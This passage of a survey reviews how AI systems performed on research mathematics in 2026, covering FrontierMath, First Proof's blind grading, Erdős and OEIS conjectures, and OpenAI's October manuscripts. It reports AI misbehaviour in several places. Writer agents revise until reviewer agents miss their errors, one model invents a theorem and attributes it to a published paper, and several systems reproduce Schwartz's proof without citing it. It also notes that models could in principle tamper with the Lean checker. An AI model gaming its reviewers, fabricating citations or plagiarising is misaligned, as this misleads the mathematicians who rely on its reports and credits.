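The last two parts involved the closest exchange. AIM produced a convincing proof of the error bound, but the human expert noticed that it relied on an unproved smoothness property. The expert thought the property was probably true and asked AIM to prove it. AIM failed, which Liu and colleagues say helped the expert see how hard the step was. The expert then suggested three possible tools, giving only their definitions and without being sure that any would apply. AIM succeeded with one of them, Schauder theory, which bounds how irregular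 a solution can be. Here the machine carried out a person's suggestion, whereas in the Kourovka case a person repaired a machine's strategy.

General-purpose models have since taken part in similar work. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (October 2026) concerns how many layers a simple neural network needs to compute functions such as the maximum of several numbers. It gives two proofs and a separate account of AI use for each. For the first, the human authors devised the overall strategy, while OpenAI's models supplied the proof of one lemma and the main construction for another. For the second, people outlined a way to combine two earlier partial results, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop the mathematics. These accounts of who did what are the researchers' own, as are those of Lackenby and Liu.

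### When review hides an error

The first difficulty Zheng and colleagues list with their system is reviewer-pleasing bias, which arises from the review process meant to catch errors. A workstream must satisfy its reviewer agents even when it cannot repair a flawed argument, so it keeps revising and sometimes produces a draft that is just as wrong but whose error the reviewers can no longer detect. Zheng and colleagues describe this as relatively rare, but give no rate, and note that people also find such arguments hard to untangle.

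To see how repeated review can have this effect, suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses the error in one draft out of ten. If the workstream submits ten different versions of a hopeless proof, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Feedback can raise that chance further, because each rejection shows the writer what the reviewer can detect. Adding reviewers helps less if they run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors.

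If this had happened to the Kourovka draft, Lackenby would have received an approved proof with no sign of where the problem was. He fixed the problem quickly because the system showed him the objection.

Reviewer and writer agents can also fail to agree. They then revise and reject indefinitely, and the reasoning becomes increasingly detached from reality, which users call a "death spiral". Some early users have learned to recognize this and trust the output less. A more lenient review rule makes such loops less likely but lets more errors through.

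One response is to trust agreement between agents less. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (August 2026) reports a proof about how fast a sequence of random rotations becomes thoroughly mixed. Its author directed parallel agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of them searched for counterexamples to proposed lemmas and removed several claims that were too strong. A collaborator ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. The paper still treats a passed AI audit as a reason for further checking and presents the result as a preliminary report that needs a human audit.

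The DeepMind paper also reports that the system can work for many hours without input, but is far worse than a person at judging what to do when it meets an unforeseen difficulty. Another limitation is that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with careful reasoning, and language models typeset flawlessly whether or not the argument is sound. The margin notes are partly meant to counter this. A system can also draft a 20-page proof in minutes that an expert needs days to check. Zheng and colleagues worry about a flood of shallow or subtly flawed papers, and about journals relying on AI reviewers that cannot judge a paper's depth or significance.

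The three success stories are also selected examples. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction varied and that some users found the system less effective, but they don't give numbers or describe an unsuccessful project in detail. In their acknowledgements, they thank more than 30 people for testing the system and Lackenby for advice on its workflow and interface. Lackenby was therefore hardly a typical user, although no DeepMind researcher intervened in the work on his problem. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI solutions to open problems in general fall short of a systematic study.

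### What a FrontierMath score leaves out

For a standardized measure, Zheng and colleagues used FrontierMath Tier 4. The tier originally had 50 problems, which professors and postdocs designed as short research projects with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, so the developers did not see them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%, a record in May 2026. The base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

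The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness's design, because some of the gain may come from extra computation. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text its models could generate, whereas Epoch AI's usual setup stops a model after a million tokens, the small units in which models read and write text. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that earlier systems had.

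Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, the update corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, of which 41 are private. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not strictly comparable.

| System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
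| AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The last three figures come from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report from September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as a rounded 98%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. By then AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems.

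OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, so contamination could have raised its models' scores. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not.

A correct final answer also reveals little about the idea behind it. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. A successful shortcut would have received the same mark on the benchmark.

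Zheng and colleagues had argued in May, well before the tier was saturated, that such scores were becoming less informative. In their view, the best systems already solve problems at least as well as experts, so progress now depends partly on other skills, such as finding relevant literature and spotting mistakes. They knew of no benchmarks for these skills in professional mathematics. They also argued that systems meant to assist mathematicians should by default be judged with a mathematician taking part. For the FrontierMath test, the co-mathematician had to run in a special mode that disabled much of what the team had built. This mode skipped the opening discussion, fixed a single goal and prevented the system from asking for help.

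They accept that problem-solving benchmarks are still the best objective measures available, and they don't propose a specific test to replace them. Judging a person and an AI working together is also hard, because a good result may be due to the person. Bérczi expects mathematicians to differ greatly in how well they use these models, and Lackenby thinks the system works best for someone who already knows the area. Separating the two contributions would require controlled comparisons of work with and without AI.

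But leaving the person out of the assessment can hide a system's contribution entirely. Experts grading the Kourovka draft blind, as a finished proof, would have had to mark it wrong, even though its strategy was sound and the repair took only a few lines.

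## First Proof: experts grade AI proofs blind

In the First Proof project, expert mathematicians grade AI proofs without knowing which system wrote them. Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams run the project, which held three rounds of ten problems in 2026. According to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the project aims to provide an objective and realistic way to assess how well AI systems solve research-level questions on their own.

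Most other evidence about AI proofs comes from announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", often without details of the cost or of how much people helped. First Proof chooses its problems in advance and, since its second round, has run the systems itself and published every result.

### From an open challenge to a controlled test

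The first batch was informal. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), two of ten AI proofs were correct in the organizers' own trials. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and, after feedback from experts, thought that at least five of the model's proofs were probably right. The organizers did not grade the entries or check how much people had contributed to them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

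For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians in a range of fields for problems they had solved but not published. Each solution had to rely on a nonstandard insight and fit on eight pages. Contributors could discuss a problem with an AI system only if the provider kept no data, and they agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Before the tests, each contributor registered a statement of what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. Another expert refereed each human proof.

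The organizers then ran four systems on their own cloud account. Each system received the ten problems and had 24 hours to return finished papers, with no further human input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt per problem. The other three were university harnesses:

- **ProofCouncil**, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich that includes Johannes Schmitt and Gergely Bérczi, ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro.
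- **The UCLA Moonshot Harness** also ran on GPT-5.5 Pro.
- **Momus**, from Princeton, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three specialists. The thirty referees did most of their work at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

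### Four grades and a rule for gaps

The referees chose among four grades, of which the first two counted as a pass.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly save |

Some referees asked where to draw the line between minor and major revisions, which determines whether a flawed proof passes. The organizers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field repairing the error. If the referee would trust the repair without checking it, the proof needed minor revisions. Otherwise, it needed major revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

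This rule gives some credit for a sound idea in an unfinished proof. The draft on finite groups that Lackenby repaired in a few lines might have passed under this rule if the referees had seen the repair as quickly as he did.

### The June results

The four systems produced 39 solutions. Five were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and Momus to one. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* concluded that language models were becoming "useful—albeit deeply flawed" research assistants.

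The registered statements make it possible to compare these results with how hard people had found the problems.

| Problem | Field | Contributors' account of the difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for the original version | 3 of 4 |
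| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Fairly short once one knows a trick | 3 of 4 |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 of 4 |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
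| 4 | Metric geometry | About two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |

The time mathematicians had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how well the AI systems would do on it. Two systems wrote essentially flawless proofs for Problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, but none came close to solving Problem 4, which had taken one mathematician a couple of weeks of part-time work. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best when a problem resembled results already in the literature.

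### A new route, a borrowed one and a missing one

**Problem 5** concerns a random process that can be pictured as a string with both ends held at height zero. The string smooths itself out, noise shakes it at every point, and an extra push acts only where its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one distribution of shapes that stays the same over time.

Jonathan Mattingly explained in his registered statement that the push was too irregular for the classical methods. One of these uses Girsanov's theorem to compare a random process with a simpler one. Mattingly and two colleagues used newer methods instead. Their team needed some members who had the main idea and others who knew how to prove the estimates.

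ProofCouncil found a way to use Girsanov's theorem after all. It first used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the accumulated effect of the push stays under control. The human proof also uses this lemma, but differently. ProofCouncil could then compare the string with one that receives no push, whose long-run behaviour mathematicians understand well. If the pushed string had two long-run patterns, it would have two with no typical shapes in common, and the comparison rules this out.

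All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and it includes a stronger intermediate result than the human proof does. Mattingly had written down his view of the obstacle beforehand, which provides good evidence that the system's approach was new to the people who knew the problem best.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its proof as complete. At the step it labeled the "key point", it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere. The organizers note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

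**Problem 2** is about Möbius bands, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In a paper published in 2025, Richard Schwartz proved that a smooth band of width 1 must be longer than √3, or about 1.73. A strip of exactly that length folds flat into an equilateral triangle. The problem is to prove the same bound for surfaces made of triangles that may stretch or shrink in certain ways, so the published theorem doesn't directly apply.

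Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He added that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

Three systems solved the problem, and all three translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to the term "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. UCLA's harness cited two older papers on the subject but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him only as background for the other half of its proof. Recognizing which argument to adapt is real mathematical work, but a reader who doesn't know the source will credit the system with Schwartz's ideas. The organizers wrote that they would have flagged such a paper from a human as plagiarism. All three solutions still passed with minor revisions because the mathematics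 was correct.

ProofCouncil borrowed only part of its proof. The second half of the problem requires bands with lengths arbitrarily close to √3, and ProofCouncil built them from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

**Problem 3** shows that a partial answer can also pass. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1, so the average total weight of the heads is p. For which values of p is the chance that the total reaches p at least p for every choice of weights?

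Small cases rule out many values. With two equal weights and p between 1/2 and 1, both coins must land heads, which has probability p², less than p. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.4 this is 0.352, which is too small. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main new idea was that the inequality would follow from a 1980s conjecture about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum. They could then use a known partial result on that conjecture.

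ProofCouncil did not make this connection, although its main tool was a case of the same conjecture, stated in different terms. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appeared to be new. All three referees passed the solution. It covers some values of p that the human proof does not, but it lacks the idea the contributors valued most.

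**Problem 4**, from Larry Guth, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge the area of a surface. The task is to show that, under certain conditions, the first box must be large enough in one of two specific senses. All four solutions received a rejection, for very different reasons:

- ProofCouncil went somewhat beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not finished. It had some of Guth's ideas, "but not the most novel idea in the solution", as one referee put it.
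- UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the problem, attributed it to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer from it.
- Momus relied on two false inequalities. Enlarging both boxes by a factor c multiplies one side of each by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

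A mathematician working on the problem might have used the first attempt but would have lost time on the third. The grades don't distinguish between the two, so anyone interested in proof ideas has to read the referees' reports.

The invented theorem was an extreme case of a common fault. Referees repeatedly found that the systems proved routine steps in great detail (one solution to Problem 9 explained that (d−1)−b = d−b−1) but skipped the hardest one, appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result.

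### Separate scores in October

For the third batch, First Proof raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages and asked referees to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored 0.

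The negative scores were meant to make silence better than a wrong answer. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof with probability p of being right would earn on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it would pay to submit only when p was above 1/2. Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld its answers to five problems.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. One of them, Humanize, used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

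| System | Base models | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from three companies | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None besides itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. In the scores that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, every system except Humanize earned full marks on two problems, those on rhizomic topology and hyperfield cubes. Only ProofCouncil solved the problems on flow entropy and Tyurin mirrors. It failed only the problem on geodesic boundaries, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67.

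First Proof (2026) puts the cost of ProofCouncil's run at $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's at $36, so the harness cost about 50 times as much and produced two more correct solutions. The organizers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research. But a harness doesn't always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone.

Humanize cost about $2,000, and each of its submissions contained major errors. The reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof infers from this that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. One harness running one model is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

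The other two scores showed weaknesses that a single grade would have hidden. Referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average for exposition, so experts probably found some of its nine correct proofs hard to follow. Under the June rules, a correct proof with poor writing and missing sources passed with minor revisions.

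### How much the results can support

Referees agreed closely on whether a proof was good enough. Jiang and colleagues list all the recommendations from June, and the referees split between passing and failing grades on only one of the 39 solutions, UCLA's answer to Problem 7, where one of the three wanted major revisions. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgments were not fully independent, but they agreed much more closely than did the language models that scored the quality of conjectures in the study by LaHue and colleagues.

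Expert review is also stricter than a system's review of its own work. The language-model verifier in Ansatz, a harness built by Jiang and colleagues, accepted proofs for nine of the October problems, but no expert has graded those proofs. In a separate experiment on the June problems, agents that reviewed their own intermediate results rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

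Ten problems are too few for fine comparisons. In October, ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra solved. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur five times in eight. Comparing batches is harder, because the problems differ. First Proof reports that both systems solved two more problems in October than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if its June total was seven, but referees passed six of its solutions. The organizers think it would probably have solved a seventh, Problem 6, but it produced no answer because OpenAI's servers returned errors.

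The selection of problems also affects the scores. A limit of 8 or 12 pages excludes work that needs a long theory. In April, contributors had also tried the candidate problems on several models, with 30 minutes per attempt. The organizers dropped two candidates that turned out to be close to published results, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The trials included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Momus ran on. They did not include GPT-5.5 Pro, the main model behind the other three systems, because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention. This put Momus at a disadvantage, and its team reports that technical faults also corrupted parts of its run.

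The grading was only partly blind. Referees did not know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI. No human papers were mixed in, so we can't tell how many mathematicians would also have received a negative score for exposition. The editors could see which system had written each solution when they turned the referees' recommendations into final verdicts in June. Readers can check those verdicts for bias by comparing them with the published reports.

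Another reason for care is that First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had entries in October, although *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes it as an independent assessment. The project discloses the donations and states that they pay for creating problems and assessing solutions, including research funding for referees, and that none of the money goes to the editors. Anthropic came fourth out of five, which gives no sign of favouritism towards donors.

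Because human input was banned, the mathematics clearly came from the system, which was impossible to tell in February. But the ban also means that the scores don't measure how well a system responds to a mathematician's hints or objections, something the AI co-mathematician did.

### No test yet for conjectures

Abouzaid and colleagues regard finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions as at least as important as proving theorems. They had no proposal for testing either and graded only proofs in June. The October batch was also limited to proofs. First Proof plans another batch for the first half of January 2027, and the only announced change is to test open-weight and frontier systems separately.

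A test of proofs can leave much of the work to people, as in Problem 7. The problem defines a shape built from the different ways to pair off letters that cancel in a word, and asks whether the shape can always be shrunk to a point. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the problem, wrote in his registered statement that "the novelty lies in the definition" of the shape, and that its properties are fairly easy to work out once one understands it. He and his collaborators spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the claim, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found counterexamples, and ProofCouncil showed that its own was a sphere, which the problem didn't require. But all four started from Sarkar's definition and didn't have to invent the shape themselves.

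## Open problems attempted in bulk

First Proof used problems whose solutions were known but unpublished. Unsolved problems give similar protection against contamination, because there is no complete solution for a model to have memorized, and there are far more of them. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217, of which 652 were still unsolved in September, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

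The protection has limits. A solution can rely heavily on published work without copying it, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that it can be hard to judge how much a solution does this. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may train on it, and a fair comparison must then exclude that problem. Even without leaks, such a test covers only part of what a collaborator does, because the model is given someone else's question. The answer may also matter to very few people.

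### How a model works with the checker

Most bulk studies rely on Lean because there are no known answers to compare against. Someone writes the problem as a formal statement, and the model tries to prove either the statement or its negation. The model writes a proof, Lean returns error messages, and the model revises until the proof passes or the budget runs out.

The loop might go as follows for the claim that d(n) = (n+1)³ − n³ always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. The model first calls a routine for linear arithmetic, which fails because the formula contains cubes, and Lean reports the failure. The model then multiplies out the cubes, which leaves it to show that 3n(n+1) is a multiple of 6. It marks that step with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the rest and warns that a gap remains. Finally, the model fills the gap by proving that n(n+1) is even.

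*Eureka* (2026) describes a free public service that runs this loop with an open-weight model. Generating text with the model takes 86% of the running time, and checking it in Lean takes 9%. Across eight benchmarks, a first run proved 83.4% of the entries, and restarting from saved work raised the share to 94.2%.

### Erdős problems and integer sequences

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, had attempted 353 open Erdős problems and resolved 9. It also resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database that lists sequences with formulas, references and often conjectures.

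*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) explains how the system produced the OEIS results. The system kept a shared stock of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain gaps. Some agents picked a sketch, tried to improve it, and could pass a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialized prover. Other agents ranked the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and higher-ranked sketches were more likely to be picked again. The search ended when a sketch had no gaps left.

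Much of this machinery may have been unnecessary. *Eureka* recounts that a basic loop solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest. In August, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave the 492 OEIS conjectures to general-purpose models in a simple harness with a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget.

| System | Limit per conjecture | Conjectures attempted | Share resolved |
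|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | Not fixed in dollars; about $10 per success | 492 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 492 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 492 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 492 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $200 | Random 100 of the 492 | 44% |

At the $50 limit, each success cost $6 to $10 on average. Giving the models access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not help, and neither did a more elaborate harness. Solve rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

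Adamczewski takes this as a sign that it may be better to give a model simple tools than to prescribe how it should work. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the main model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't show whether the approach or better models made the difference.

The models could run any command in their workspace, so they could in principle have tampered with Lean. Adamczewski therefore let only the text of the proof leave the workspace. A clean copy of Lean then compiled the proof, and a separate program much like comparator checked the result.

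Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to choose 500 from 2,649 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automatic proof. Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of the final set, and 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. The results are good evidence that AI can settle many minor questions cheaply, but they provide little evidence about whether it can settle major ones.

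### Problems chosen for their importance

Epoch AI has two benchmarks of more prominent problems. The solution to each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems is an object that is hard to find but easy for a computer program, called a verifier, to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to search one by one.

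In August, Epoch AI marked this problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic credited a solution to three people and Claude. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the label as provisional because further details might show that people supplied the core ideas. Epoch AI first counted another August solution, to a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, as human because its authors could not separate the AI's reasoning from their own. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which people directed the work but would probably have failed without AI. The number of problems "solved by AI" therefore depends on how independently Epoch AI judges the AI to have worked.

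The success rate also depends on which problems remain in the set. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported the proof of a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, which Brian had rated "moderately interesting". In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It removed two others because their verifiers might reject correct solutions. By Adamczewski's account, Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect system would fall well short of 100%. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts in June, which makes success rates harder for outsiders to calculate.

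For FrontierMath Erdős, the second benchmark, Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered significant and difficult, about a tenth of those still open. Models must supply a Lean proof or disproof within 72 hours and a budget of $300 per problem. In the first results, from September, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

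Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved three more problems:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different totals. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least c × 2ⁿ, for some fixed c > 0. The disproof means that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

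All the attempts, successful and failed, cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Counting only the successful ones would badly underestimate the project's cost.

### The unit distance conjecture

The best-known AI result on an Erdős problem came a few months before FrontierMath Erdős appeared. Let u(n) be the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly 1 apart when someone places n points in the plane. For four points the answer is 5, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that u(n) grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gives the precise form: for every ε > 0 and all large n,

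u(n) < n^(1+ε)

Erdős had reason to think this was the right rate because of square grids. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Allowing for signs and order, a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. If the grid is shrunk so that this distance becomes 1, n points give nearly 8n pairs at distance 1. Larger grids allow distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways, so the count eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but it stays below n^(1+ε).

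On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n.

The grid helps explain the counterexample. Each point (a, b) can be written as a + bi, where i² = −1. In this number system, 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and 13 = (3+2i)(3−2i). Choosing one factor from each gives (2+i)(3+2i) = 4 + 7i and (2+i)(3−2i) = 8 − i, which are two of the 16 steps of length √65. The counterexample uses larger number systems from algebraic number theory, in which the number of such choices grows much faster, so the number of steps of equal length grows like a fixed power of n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes this as bringing in ideas from a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

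According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians greatly improved the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. The number theorist Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. The original proof was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A model required to write this proof in Lean might have reached its spending limit after finding the right idea, and a benchmark would have recorded a failure.

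eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. Readers can't calculate a success rate from a single success without knowing how many problems were attempted.

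### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI said almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

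Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down OpenAI's claims in *On mass-produced math*. The percentages below are theirs, and the numbers of problems are calculated from them.

| Category | Share of the 372 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in full | 63% | About 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | About 100 |
| With a complete Lean certificate | 42% | About 156 |
| Solved by a counterexample | 21% | 78 |

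One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved the following month, lowers the exponent to 1/2. OpenAI says that the 7/8 result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate the resources it required.

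Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research at this level.

A manuscript is harder to check when it relies on others. In 1970, mathematicians established that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of OpenAI's manuscripts presents a proof of the same result for solutions in fractions, but the proof relies on two other new results in the release. A referee who finds no fault in its 62 pages still has to check those two results.

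OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The repository includes prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. The summaries condense the model's attempts, so an outsider can't use them to reconstruct how it found an idea. Credit for some of OpenAI's results is also disputed.

### Three success rates that cannot be compared

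The May study and the October release give three success rates:

| Problems | Successes | Attempted | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus | 9 | 353 | 2.5% | Formal proof or disproof |
| OEIS conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus | 44 | 492 | 8.9% | Formal proof or disproof |
| OpenAI's October problems | 372 | About 4,000 | 9.3% | Full or partial result, with or without Lean |

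The success rates of OpenAI's model and AlphaProof Nexus can't be compared directly. OpenAI's rate falls to about 5.9% if only problems solved in full are counted, and to 3.9% if only those with complete Lean certificates are. But OpenAI's problems were much harder than the OEIS conjectures. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems, and report that 90 of those with apparent proofs appear on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

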